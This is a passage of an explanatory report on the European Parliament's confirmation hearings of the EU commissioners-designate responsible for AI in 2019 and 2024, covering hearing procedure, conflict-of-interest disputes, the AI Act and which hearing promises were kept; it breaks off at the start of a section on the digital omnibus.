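# European Parliament hearings of the digital and research commissioners on AI, 2019 and 2024

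## How Parliament questions future commissioners

The European Commission is the executive arm of the European Union and the only body that can propose most EU laws. Its 27 members, one from each member state, form the College of Commissioners. Parliament votes on a new College every five years, and before that vote its committees question each commissioner-designate (a nominee whom Parliament has not yet approved) in public. Four of these hearings were for people who went on to run EU policy on artificial intelligence. In autumn 2019, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) questioned Margrethe Vestager of Denmark, the nominee for digital policy and competition, and Thierry Breton of France, the nominee for the internal market. In November 2024, they questioned Henna Virkkunen of Finland, the nominee for technology, security and democracy, and Ekaterina Zaharieva of Bulgaria, the nominee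 for start-ups, research and innovation. All four appeared before the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), alone or alongside other committees.

The EU treaties do not provide for hearings of individual nominees. Parliament has had a vote on the College as a whole since the Maastricht Treaty, and it based the hearings on that vote, as Russack (2024) explains in *Confirmation hearings and voting in the new Commission*. Parliament argued that its consent would mean little if MEPs could not examine the nominees. Commission President Jacques Delors and his successor, Jacques Santer, were sceptical at first. They feared that judging nominees one by one would damage the principle that the College decides and answers collectively. This tension remains, because MEPs question individuals but can reject only the whole College, and each nominee makes promises on behalf of a body that decides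 jointly.

### From nomination to written answers

National leaders propose a Commission President, whom Parliament elects. The governments then put forward their candidates, and the President-elect interviews them, assigns portfolios and sends each nominee a mission letter setting out the post's tasks. In Breton's letter, Ursula von der Leyen asked him to "lead the work on a coordinated European approach on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Alzheimer Europe's *Thierry Breton has been confirmed by MEPs as the European Commissioner-designate*, 2019).

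Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee then checks nominees for conflicts of interest, and no hearing takes place without its clearance. Nominees declare investments above €10,000, including those of their partners and children, and list their past employers. The committee can ask for more information, recommend that a nominee give up an asset or part of the policy portfolio, or conclude in a serious case that the person cannot do the job. It has no power to investigate, so it depends on what nominees choose to disclose. In 2019 it stopped two nominees, from Hungary and Romania. By 10 October 2024 it had found no conflict in any of that year's declarations, according to the EP Think Tank's *Parliament's confirmation hearings of the Commissioners-designate* (2024).

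Nominees also answer written questions, and Parliament publishes the answers before the hearing. The current rules date from the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform 'Parliament 2024'* (2024). Every nominee gets two standard questions, one on competence and independence and one on managing the portfolio and working with Parliament. A committee that hears a nominee alone adds five. Committees that share a hearing add three each, and each committee that is only invited to take part adds one. This gives eight questions for Zaharieva and twelve for Virkkunen.

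In practice the number of questions is much higher. The rules forbid sub-questions, yet Russack found 75 questions and sub-questions for the 2024 justice nominee and 49 for the home affairs nominee. The extra questions did not increase scrutiny. Parliament's staff usually draft the questions, Commission staff draft the replies, and the Commission's Secretariat-General makes the wording consistent across portfolios. A written answer on AI is therefore better evidence of what Commission departments had agreed than of what the nominee thinks.

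### The hearing and its time limits

A hearing normally lasts three hours, or up to four for an unusually large portfolio. ITRE chair Borys Budka read out the 2024 time limits at the start of the European Parliament's *Hearing of Ekaterina Zaharieva, Commissioner-designate* (2024). The nominee had up to 15 minutes for an opening statement and five for a closing one. In the first round, each coordinator, the MEP who speaks for a political group in the committee, had a five-minute slot: one minute for a question, two for the answer, one for a follow-up and one for the reply. Later slots lasted three minutes, with one minute for the question, two for the answer and no follow-up. These went to other MEPs in proportion to the size of their groups, then to the chair of the invited committee, then to the groups again in reverse order.

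With eight political groups, the coordinators' round takes 40 minutes. That round and the two statements leave two hours, enough for at most 40 questions. The nominee answers each question once before the next MEP changes the subject.

Even the coordinators' round was less searching than its format suggests. Christian Ehler, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), asked Zaharieva how she would protect the independence of the EU's next research programme and secure it a budget of at least €200 billion. She said she had "only two minutes" and promised to fight for an independent programme and a bigger budget, but named no figure. Ehler then used his one follow-up to raise a different subject, an environmental test for grant applications. Dan Nica, of the Social Democrats (S&D), used his minute to complain about how the EU spends research money, how little of the research reaches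 the market and how evaluators favour well-known applicants. In his follow-up, he remarked on her answer about anonymous evaluation, then turned to the 31 documents an applicant has to produce.

Russack sees this as a general pattern. MEPs rarely follow up on the previous speaker's point because they want to be seen raising their own, and nominees are "often easily let off the hook". *Confirmation hearings of the Commissioners-designate* (2024), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists vague answers and a reluctance to make political commitments among the main criticisms of past nominees. The format is particularly ill-suited to a technical subject like AI, which can come up only in isolated one-minute questions unless a coordinator picks it for the one exchange with a follow-up.

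The 2019 format was somewhat different. Parliament's notice of Breton's hearing, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Hearings of new Commissioners-designate to take place on 14 November*, provided for 25 one-minute questions, with a possible follow-up from the MEP who had asked. The formal rules thus gave ordinary MEPs a chance to press a point, and they lost that chance in 2024. Russack nonetheless considers the coordinators' guaranteed exchange an improvement on earlier practice.

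### The verdict

After the hearing, the chair and the coordinators meet behind closed doors to decide whether the nominee is fit to be a commissioner and whether he or she is fit for the particular portfolio. Coordinators' votes are weighted by their group's seats. Approval requires the support of coordinators who represent at least two-thirds of the committee members belonging to a political group. Without that majority, the coordinators can send more written questions, call the nominee back for another 90 minutes, or do both. If that also fails, the full committee votes, and a simple majority is enough.

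Invited committees have no vote in the evaluation. Their chairs may attend the closed meeting, and their opinions go into an annex to the evaluation letter. Virkkunen's portfolio included security and democracy, yet the Committee on Civil Liberties was only an invited committee, a choice that Russack describes as controversial.

Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups then close the hearings, and the full Parliament votes. Under Rule 129, as published by the European Parliament (2025), Parliament elects or rejects the entire Commission in a roll-call vote, by a majority of the votes cast. It approved the first von der Leyen Commission on 27 November 2019 by 461 votes to 157, with 89 abstentions, and the second in November 2024.

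### The rejection of Sylvie Goulard

Breton was France's second choice. Its first, Sylvie Goulard, appeared before ITRE and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) on 2 October 2019. She did not win over enough coordinators, and the two committees heard her again on 10 October. They then rejected her by 82 votes to 29, with one abstention, according to Agence Europe's *Dropped by EPP and part of S&D, Sylvie Goulard has been rejected* (2019). At that stage she needed a simple majority.

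Goulard's integrity was the main issue. The EU's anti-fraud office and the French authorities were investigating whether she had used a parliamentary assistant for political work in France, and a US think tank had paid her €10,000 a month, according to The Irish Times' *French nominee for European Commission rejected by MEPs*. She had already lost a ministerial post in Paris over the assistant affair. In the EPP Group's *Sylvie Goulard couldn't take the issue of double standards off the table* (2019), the group's vice-chair Esther de Lange asked how someone unfit to be a French minister could be fit to be a commissioner. The Greens also voted against her, though they acknowledged in Greens/EFA's *Parliament rejects Goulard* (2019) that she had made "some good steps on content".

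The French president's office attributed the result to a "political game", according to Euronews' *France's Sylvie Goulard rejected by members of European parliament* (2019). That explanation has some merit, because the EPP and the Social Democrats had each just lost a nominee in the Legal Affairs Committee, and some observers thought that a liberal now had to be rejected too. But the ethics questions about Goulard were also real. Her rejection meant that France had to find another candidate (Breton, who brought conflict-of-interest questions of his own), and it delayed Parliament's vote on the whole College, planned for 23 October, by five weeks.

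So Parliament can refuse a nominee in practice, whatever the treaties provide. It has used that power far more over nominees' personal suitability than over policy. Russack lists seven nominees who failed between 2004 and 2019, none of them for declining to promise a law. Most failed over suspected conflicts of interest, one over inexperience and a poor hearing, and one over his views on homosexuality and the role of women.

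### What a promise binds a commissioner to

A promise made at a hearing binds a commissioner politically but not legally, because a commissioner cannot make law alone. The College must agree to propose a law, and Parliament and the member states' governments must then adopt it. A nominee can therefore promise to propose something or to fight for it, but cannot guarantee the outcome.

MEPs can still press commissioners after the hearings. Under Parliament's rules, the responsible committee reviews each commissioner's hearing commitments in a yearly dialogue. Parliament also keeps lists of these commitments. *Tracking the EU Commissioners' commitments* (2022) followed those made in 2019 up to mid-term, and cautioned that international crises had since shifted some priorities. The European Parliament's *Commitments made at the confirmation hearings of the Commissioners-designate 2024-2029* (2025)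 covers the current College. MEPs can put written and oral questions to a commissioner, and since the 2024 reform they can also call "special scrutiny hearings" during the term, as Euronews (2024) reported.

The Framework Agreement between Parliament and the Commission gives MEPs stronger tools. Von der Leyen and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, signed a revised version on 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026). The European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026) contains the text. If Parliament formally requests a law, the Commission has three months to reply. It must then make a proposal within a year, include one in the following year's work programme or give detailed reasons for doing neither. If Parliament asks the Commission President to withdraw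 confidence in a commissioner, she must make that person resign or explain her refusal to MEPs at their next session.

Parliament can go further and pass a motion of censure, which removes the entire Commission. As of October 2024 it had never dismissed a Commission this way, though the threat drove the Santer Commission to resign in 1999. Censure would be far out of proportion to one broken promise on AI. MEPs can realistically make a commissioner explain the failure in public, but only if the promise was specific enough to show that it was broken. Many promises are too vague for that. Russack cites a judgement by Richard Corbett and colleagues that most of the commitments nominees made in 2019 were "non-committal", and she notes that the Commission's Secretariat-General resists the practice of extracting commitments.

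### Two committees and four hearings

Digital policy is split between ITRE and IMCO. ITRE covers industry and research, including the funding, computers and chips behind AI. IMCO covers consumer protection and the rules for selling goods and services across the EU, including AI systems. Breton's mission letter covered both sides, from high-performance computing to the day-to-day running of the single market. When two or more committees are responsible for significant parts of a portfolio and none has the stronger claim, they hear the nominee jointly. Vestager was also to keep the competition portfolio, which brought in a third lead committee, Economic and Monetary Affairs. Zaharieva's research post belonged mainly to ITRE. Sharing a hearing makes the time problem worse. Six committees took part in Virkkunen's hearing, four of them by invitation.

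The 2019 committees in the table come from Parliament's timetable, as reproduced in EuroPAP News' *Schedule* (2019). The timetable predates Breton's nomination, so his row gives the committees scheduled for Goulard's hearing for the same post.

| Nominee | Hearing | Portfolio | Lead committees | Invited committees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margrethe Vestager | 8 October 2019 | Digital policy and competition | ITRE, IMCO, Economic and Monetary Affairs | Legal Affairs | Passed |
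| Thierry Breton | 14 November 2019 | Internal market | ITRE, IMCO | Legal Affairs, Culture and Education (as for Goulard) | Passed the same day with a two-thirds majority |
| Ekaterina Zaharieva | 5 November 2024 | Start-ups, research and innovation | ITRE | Culture and Education | Passed the same day with a two-thirds majority; minority view from The Left |
| Henna Virkkunen | 12 November 2024 | Tech sovereignty, security and democracy | ITRE, IMCO | Civil Liberties, Legal Affairs, Foreign Affairs, Culture and Education | Passed on 20 November with a two-thirds majority |

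Vestager "successfully passed", according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager pledges 'to make Europe more like itself'*. The EPP, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the conservatives backed Breton, while the Greens and the radical left were unhappy, according to Agence Europe's *After a successful hearing, Thierry Breton receives strong support from European Parliament*.

BTA's *European Parliament Greenlights Ekaterina Zaharieva for European Commissioner* (2024) reported that seven of ITRE's eight coordinators supported Zaharieva. The Left was the exception, and its objections appear in an annex to the evaluation letter published by the European Parliament (2024). They concerned research with military uses, cooperation with Israel, gaps between rich and poor research countries, small firms' access to funding, climate and nuclear energy, but not AI. An EPP member of the committee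 told BTA that The Left had not yet backed any nominee, so its dissent is weak evidence about Zaharieva in particular.

Virkkunen waited eight days for her result because the political groups put off decisions on 13 November and did not clear the vice-presidents until 20 November, according to a Greens/EFA timeline. The delay was not a sign of doubts about her, and the letter from the two committee chairs, Budka and Cavazzini (2024), has no minority view attached.

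### The AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, between the two pairs of hearings. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few uses outright, among them social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. High-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight before anyone can sell them. Some other systems are subject to transparency duties. For instance, people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also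 assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. None of this existed in 2019, so MEPs could ask Vestager and Breton only what a future law should look like. By November 2024 the Act was in force, though most of its duties did not yet apply, and Virkkunen was the nominee who would have to put it into practice.

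## 2019: Vestager and Breton on a first AI law

Both 2019 nominees inherited Ursula von der Leyen's promise to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. She made the promise in the political guidelines she gave Parliament in July 2019, before MEPs elected her Commission President.

This was a change of course. In May 2018 Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, told ITRE that his department planned no AI legislation before Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission left office in autumn 2019, Agence Europe reported. Parliament was not pushing hard for a law either. In February 2019 it debated an ITRE report on industrial policy for AI. The speeches, recorded in the European Parliament's *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), were mostly about investment, jobs and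 competition with China and the United States. Ashley Fox, the British Conservative who drafted the report, urged colleagues not to be "a Parliament of Luddites". ITRE wanted a code of ethics that would "encourage the good actors and deter the bad ones".

Some MEPs wanted binding rules. Michaela Šojdrová of the EPP asked for common EU rules because some member states were already trying to write their own for autonomous robots. Eugen Freund of the Social Democrats called effective European regulation a matter of the highest urgency. Parliament also regretted that the Commission had proposed nothing on liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. Commissioner Karmenu Vella replied that the substance was "very complex" and offered a report by early summer.

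In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and companies began testing them that summer. Vestager and Breton had to explain how the Commission would get from these guidelines to a law in 100 days.

### Vestager's promise

Vestager's written answers to MEPs in *Europe Fit for Digital Age Ambitions* already softened von der Leyen's wording. She wrote that the Commission intended to "put forward proposals developing the European approach" to AI in its first 100 days. In Brussels a "proposal" usually means a draft law, but it can also mean something less. In the same answer she said the subject required "a wide and thorough consultation", including of the companies testing the guidelines. The Commission normally gives the public 12 weeks to comment on a major initiative. That would take 84 of the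 100 days, leaving at most 16 to read the replies and draft a law.

She was more definite about existing law. She promised to review the EU's rules on product safety and liability, so that the buyer of a smart fridge would have the same protection as the buyer of an ordinary one.

The public relations firm Edelman counted 13 questions on digital policy and 10 on competition at the hearing on 8 October. It reported that MEPs asked whether the 100-day deadline was over-ambitious and whether a law might stifle innovation. Vestager replied, "We are in a hurry", and said she would avoid over-regulation by listening closely to the businesses and other groups affected. Neither answer settled whether the result would be binding, and the press coverage was also unclear. Science|Business' *Vestager promises Europe will go its own way on artificial intelligence rules* (2019) reported that she had promised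 "rules", while Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI* referred to both rules and guidelines.

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, asked the most specific question about AI. Her transcript in *Hearing of Margrethe Vestager* (Geese, 2019) gives the full exchange. She first asked whether Vestager would rule out microtargeted advertising, and Vestager said she did not yet know the details of the planned law on digital services. Geese turned to AI in her follow-up. She said studies had shown that automated systems often disadvantage women, people of colour, LGBTQI people and the poor, and asked how the 100-day framework would prevent discrimination, especially from biased datasets.

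Vestager agreed with the concern. She said AI is "not any wiser than the data you feed it" and that without action it would "cement the inequalities that we have already". She referred to the fifth of the expert group's requirements, which covers discrimination, and said that where designers had not removed bias, humans had to oversee the system and correct it. She called bias "one of the core questions" for the coming framework but did not commit to a standard for data, a test for bias or a penalty. Edelman's list of topics does not include facial recognition, which dominated the argument three months later.

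### One commissioner, two roles

Vestager was to enforce competition law against technology companies while coordinating the laws that would govern them. She would also promote Europe's digital industry, whose American rivals she had repeatedly fined. Before the hearing, Bruegel's *Questions to the Competition Commissioner-designate* (2019) suggested that MEPs explore how the two roles fitted together. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Competition-related takeaways from Vestager's European Parliament Hearing* that no commissioner had combined them before. But Edelman counted only two MEPs who asked about the combination.

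She told them that the whole College adopts competition decisions and that the Commission's Legal Service and chief economist check them. This was a weak answer, because the College also adopts everything else, and colleagues usually rely on the commissioner who knows the case. In her written answers, she called independence in casework "simply non-negotiable" but saw "no trade-offs" between the roles, only synergies, because she could use what she learned from competition work when designing regulation. That was a real advantage, but her critics were worried about this mixing of roles.

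Von der Leyen's division of the departments offered a better defence. As the think tank cep explained in *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019), Vestager would run the competition department and only coordinate digital policy. The department that would draft an AI law reported to the commissioner for the internal market. After MEPs rejected Sylvie Goulard for that post, it went to Breton.

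### Breton, "commissioner of data"

In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Breton (2019) wrote that he would take charge of a regulatory framework for "human-centric AI" and coordinate it with Vestager. The framework would guarantee respect for fundamental rights, add to the existing safety and liability laws and stop member states from passing conflicting rules. He was vaguer than Vestager about timing. He wrote that he would "lead the work on proposals" in the first 100 days, which did not commit him to publishing any.

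He sounded quite different at the hearing on 14 November. According to Edelman, he said "I won't be the voice of regulation on AI". Regulation would come from the College, with his support, he said, and he would be "the commissioner of data". Agence Europe reported that he expected to use the 100 days mainly to establish "guidelines on ethical aspects" and did not want to settle the matter too quickly. But the EU had already had such guidelines for seven months. His spoken remarks are probably a better guide to his own view than the written answers, which staff drafted. He may also have been leaving the subject to Vestager, who was to outrank him.

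He said more about industrial data, the information that factories, vehicles and machines generate. He rejected the idea that Europe had already lost to the United States and China. He argued that the data existed and that the task was to give European companies access to it, if its owners agreed. In writing, he promised "common European data spaces", shared pools of data for particular sectors. The EU later passed two laws in this area, the Data Governance Act of 2022 and the Data Act of 2023. He also promised to adapt the Machinery Directive, the main safety law for robots, to AI. In 2023 the EU adopted a replacement for the directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day as the AI Act.

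His promises on cloud and supercomputing were much looser. He undertook to "coordinate and support projects" in these and other fields, including quantum computing, low-power processors and blockchain, using EU research money, partnerships with industry and joint subsidies from several governments. He gave no budget, number of machines or date for any of them, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion in subsidies from seven member states for a joint cloud project. Another commissioner was responsible for the research programme. Parliament heard Mariya Gabriel for that portfolio in 2019 and Iliana Ivanova in 2023, but neither was responsible for the AI law.

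Breton grouped all this under "technological sovereignty". He denied that the term was protectionist and defined it as "having European technological alternatives in vital areas" where Europe depended on others. His tools included subsidies, public procurement and the screening of foreign takeovers. The policy could still be protectionist under that definition, since a government that wants a European alternative to exist may have to favour it over a cheaper or better foreign one. Breton's former company could also expect to benefit from such a policy.

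### The Atos problem

Breton had run Atos, a French technology group, from 2008 until he left to become a commissioner. Atos sold cloud services, cybersecurity and supercomputers, all of which fell within his new portfolio. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory saw "a striking and massive overlap" and calculated that Atos had received nearly €107 million from the Commission in 2018 alone, according to Agence Europe's *Thierry Breton narrowly passes first stage in European Parliament*. LobbyControl (2019), a German transparency group, counted 24 meetings between Atos and senior Commission officials since November 2014.

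The Legal Affairs Committee cleared Breton on 12 November, voting 12 to 11 in a secret ballot not to send him further questions about his interests. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the radical left and the far-right Identity and Democracy group had wanted to send them, while the EPP, the liberals and the conservatives had not. Goulard had passed the same stage by 14 votes to 4. Manon Aubry of the radical left said she came out "completely disgusted" and accused the EPP in particular of applying a softer standard to Breton, who came from its own political family. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, answered that the committee had never seen such a complete declaration. *Audition de M. Thierry Breton* (Matt, 2019), a note written for the Green MEP Marie Toussaint, disputed this and listed posts missing from the declaration, including the management of Atos International from 2009 to 2015.

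Breton went further with his finances than the rules required. He sold his Atos shares for around €45 million, according to Telecompaper's *Breton passes hearing to become EU digital commissioner* (2019), and resigned from all his company posts. At the hearing, he held up a thick file of sale certificates and said he had sold the shares on the market and "to no one in my family". He added that his pension no longer depended on how Atos performed.

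His promise to stand aside was narrower. In his written answers he committed to staying out of any "financial, contractual or similar management decision" that directly affected Atos or another part of the group, and to leaving those decisions to another commissioner. At the hearing he said he would never meet Atos staff alone in his office, but he refused to give up whole areas of his portfolio. He could therefore still press for the EU to buy more of what Atos sold, as long as he took no part in awarding the company a contract. This mattered because the EU's supercomputing partnership later bought several machines from Atos, including Leonardo in Bologna.

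Sergey Lagodinsky, the Green vice-chair of the Legal Affairs Committee, had identified this weakness before the hearing. In a Greens/EFA statement, he asked for more clarity on when and how Breton would withdraw from policy decisions that could benefit Atos, and hoped that ITRE and IMCO would "delve into these details". The two committees did so only in part. The Greens and the radical left pressed the point, but Tiemo Wölken of Germany was the only Social Democrat to do so, although his group had voted for more questions two days earlier. Agence Europe reported that Breton received 98 votes in the end. The Greens and the radical left still objected that the head of one of France's largest listed companies was moving directly into the Commission.

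Their objection was sound on policy. Selling the shares removed Breton's financial stake, the most serious problem, but not his contacts or his habit of looking at the market as a supplier does. A recusal limited to contracts did not address either of these.

### From White Paper to law

The new Commission took office on 1 December 2019. Vestager and Breton returned to Parliament's committees on 27 and 28 January 2020. By then, journalists had obtained a draft of the Commission's AI plans, as Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans* describes. In the draft, the Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk uses, together with targeted changes to safety and liability law. The draft also included two options the Commission liked less: a voluntary label for ethical AI, and special duties for public authorities, possibly with a temporary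 moratorium on facial recognition.

The moratorium divided MEPs. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, supported it and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, opposed it. With almost 60 of the 100 days gone, Vestager said that the Commission had not decided. The whole scheme depended on recognising high-risk uses, and Lagodinsky asked how the Commission would do so. "We don't have an answer yet", Vestager replied. Breton suggested that health should count as high-risk.

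On 19 February 2020, its 81st day in office, the Commission published a White Paper, a non-binding document that sets out policy options for public comment. The Commission answered Lagodinsky with a two-part test. Mandatory requirements would apply if an AI system was used in a risky sector, such as health or transport, and the use was likely to cause significant harm. Some uses, including recruitment and remote facial identification, would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission dropped the moratorium on facial recognition and called for a public debate instead. More than 1,200 companies, public bodies, campaign groups and individuals responded to the consultation. In October 2020, Parliament sent the Commission its own draft of a law on AI ethics.

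The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nearly 17 months after taking office. The proposal replaced the double test with a list of high-risk uses, which companies could check more easily. It also barred the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats and missing children. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions, but governments insisted on keeping them, and the final text allows these uses under conditions that include approval by a court or an independent authority. The Act also goes well beyond what Vestager offered Geese on bias, by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

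Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Vestager had also promised a review of liability. A revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and therefore AI, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Was the 100-day promise kept?

Von der Leyen had originally promised legislation, but the Commission published a consultation paper, which imposed no duties on companies and gave no rights to people harmed by AI systems. The draft law came more than 400 days after the deadline. The Commission cannot claim that the work was unexpectedly hard, because Vella had told Parliament in February 2019 that liability alone was too complex for a quick proposal, and the Commission knew its own consultation rules when von der Leyen named the date.

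Vestager has a better case, since she promised "proposals developing the European approach", and the White Paper did contain proposals of a kind. Some governments seem to have expected no more than that. A Danish letter to the new commissioners, published by the Danish parliament's European affairs committee in *Breve til nyudnævnte kommissærer*, welcomed the aim of delivering "a European approach" in 100 days and did not call it a law. The White Paper also went beyond the ethical guidelines that Breton had promised.

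Waiting also improved the law. At the end of January 2020 the commissioner in charge could not say what made a use high-risk. A bill published six weeks later would have had to define high-risk uses by guesswork or by the double test that the Commission later abandoned. In the extra year, the Commission drew up a clearer list of uses and assessed the costs, and Parliament had a chance to set out its own ideas in writing.

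That argument has limits, because even after the extra year, the 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. Governments and MEPs added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them one of the most disputed parts of the law. The missed deadline also delayed the law by only about 13 months, less than the bargaining that followed, and the Act entered into force more than three years after the proposal.

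On balance, von der Leyen should not have made her promise, and the Commission was right to break it. MEPs had some warning, because Breton told them on 14 November 2019 that the 100 days would mainly produce guidelines. They voted the new Commission into office 13 days later.

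## 2024: questions on the AI Act, red tape and copyright

In her opening statement at her hearing on 12 November 2024, Henna Virkkunen promised to have the AI Act "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation" and to cut reporting obligations and red tape. Most of the Act had yet to take effect, with the first bans due in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2025 and most duties for high-risk AI systems in August 2026. The two promises conflict if simplifying the Act means delaying or weakening it, and by 2026 MEPs had to vote on whether to do so.

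The hearing lasted just over three hours, according to the European Parliament's verbatim report, *Confirmation Hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024), and only part of that time went to AI rules. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election a week earlier, and many MEPs used their minute to talk about Elon Musk, his platform X and the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

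### Red tape

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, was the first to bring up the AI Act. He doubted that it and the EU's other recent digital laws would make Europe more competitive. He asked Virkkunen to stop the Commission from overregulating. He also asked whether she would keep giving priority to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a risk before the evidence is conclusive, and whether she saw the United States as a competitor or a partner. After answering the question about the United States, she said the Commission had to take the criticism of overregulation seriously and cut reporting duties, but that companies also needed rules because legal certainty helped them to invest. She did not promise to stop any regulation and did not mention the precautionary principle. Müller asked in his follow-up about censorship on social media.

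Svenja Hahn, a German member of the liberal Renew group, told Virkkunen that she had been "very vague". Hahn asked how Virkkunen would measure the planned cuts of 25% to 35% in bureaucracy and which rules she would cut. Hahn also asked for a commitment to "one in, two out", meaning that the Commission would remove two burdens for each one it added. She asked how implementation could offset the weaknesses of the AI Act's text and make it easier for companies to comply.

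In her reply, Virkkunen firmly committed to asking her staff on her first day to list every reporting obligation in EU digital law, and to bringing Parliament a "fitness check" after a year, a review of how well the digital laws work together and what they cost. She said nothing specific about the AI Act and did not address "one in, two out". Hahn asked about it again in her follow-up, but also asked about American pressure over the Digital Services Act and about transatlantic cooperation, and Virkkunen answered only the new questions.

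The pledge would have been awkward for her because she had just announced several new laws. Once in office, she gave ITRE a "rather long list" of planned legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends European technological competitiveness in face of criticism*.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, said that companies needed "more engineers, not more lawyers" and asked how Virkkunen would remove overlaps between laws. Virkkunen promised the list again and said she saw the best opportunities to simplify in telecoms and cybersecurity. She did not name the AI Act, but the Commission proposed to amend it a year later. Kokalari became one of the two MEPs who steered the amendments through Parliament.

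### Public services and facial recognition

Henrik Dahl, a Danish EPP member, complained that discussion of AI often focused on the downsides, and asked how the Commission would help public bodies adopt it effectively and safely. On safety, Virkkunen cited the AI Act. She acknowledged that AI systems had already discriminated against people, and said that systems which help decide on jobs or social benefits would have to meet higher standards and pass an assessment before reaching the market. She argued that with those rules in place, the public sector could be "without fear". She also promised an "Apply AI" strategy to encourage the use of AI in health care and other services. The standards she described did not apply then, and still did not in December 2026.

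Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, asked the most precise questions about the Act, including one on facial recognition. The Act bans companies and authorities from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. McNamara asked how Virkkunen would prevent governments from using this exemption to acquire such databases. She said that the Commission had to monitor developments in the member states carefully, and that the Act classed remote biometric identification as high-risk. Neither point met his concern, because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to exempt systems either. The Commission could observe the practice but would have little to enforce.

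McNamara also asked whether the AI Office would enforce the Act transparently. Virkkunen offered to work closely with the group of MEPs following implementation, but did not say what the Office would publish. She did not answer his question about whether she would use Article 19 of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms, to prevent existing foundation models (large general-purpose models) from stifling innovation. Article 19 allows the Commission to investigate whether the law should cover new kinds of service. She came closest to an answer a few minutes later, when Marc Botenga of The Left asked how to keep public money for AI from strengthening the companies that already dominate the market. She said the Commission had to look "very carefully" at the Digital Markets Act to prevent closed ecosystems, but did not mention Article 19 or AI models.

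### Copyright

Two invited committees each used their single question to ask about creative work. Ilhan Kyuchyuk, who chaired the Legal Affairs Committee, asked whether the EU should offer only targeted help, such as making it easier for rightsholders and AI companies to agree on licences, or take a new approach to copyright and generative AI.

Virkkunen preferred to start with the existing rules. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs. She encouraged the two sides to agree on licences and said the 2026 evaluation of the directive would be the time to consider improvements. She also said that nobody should make a business out of other people's work without compensating them. That goes well beyond the directive, which doesn't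 require developers to pay for works whose authors haven't opted out. If she meant it literally, she was calling for a change in the law, but she did not promise one.

Virkkunen went a little further in her written answers, saying that the Commission should investigate whether it could set up licensing and mediation mechanisms, with balanced terms that would also give smaller European developers access to good data. She promised that the Commission would examine the legal status of content that AI generates on its own, a subject Kyuchyuk had raised and she had skipped in the hearing. She also promised to work with the commissioner for culture on a strategy for AI in the cultural industries.

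Emma Rafowicz, vice-chair of the Culture Committee, asked how Virkkunen would protect journalists and artists, and mentioned AI as one of the pressures on them. Virkkunen did not mention AI in her reply. She again called for fair pay, but her examples came from video streaming, where she wanted filmmakers to see how their films performed so they could negotiate better contracts.

### Five promises that can be checked

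Most of what Virkkunen said about AI rules was too general to test. Five commitments were specific enough.

| Promise | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| List all reporting duties in EU digital law, starting on her first day | Unclear. This was an instruction to her own staff, and she did not promise to publish the list |
| Bring a digital fitness check to Parliament after one year | Begun but not finished on time. The Commission opened a public consultation in November 2025 and kept it open until March 2026 |
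| Increase the AI Office from 70 staff to 130 in 2025 | Reached by June 2026 at the latest, when the Office had more than 140 |
| Issue guidelines on banned uses of AI | Kept. The Commission published them in February 2025, two days after the bans took effect |
| Review the copyright rules in 2026 | Result unclear. The directive already required a review, to start no earlier than June 2026 |

Virkkunen's promises were modest. The guidelines were already in preparation when she spoke, and the copyright review was due regardless of who became commissioner. She added the list and the fitness check herself, but both are preparatory steps that do not relieve companies of any duties. The Commission's main attempt to reduce those duties was a set of amendments that she had not mentioned at the hearing.

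### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. One part, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was mainly meant to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards for them were not ready.

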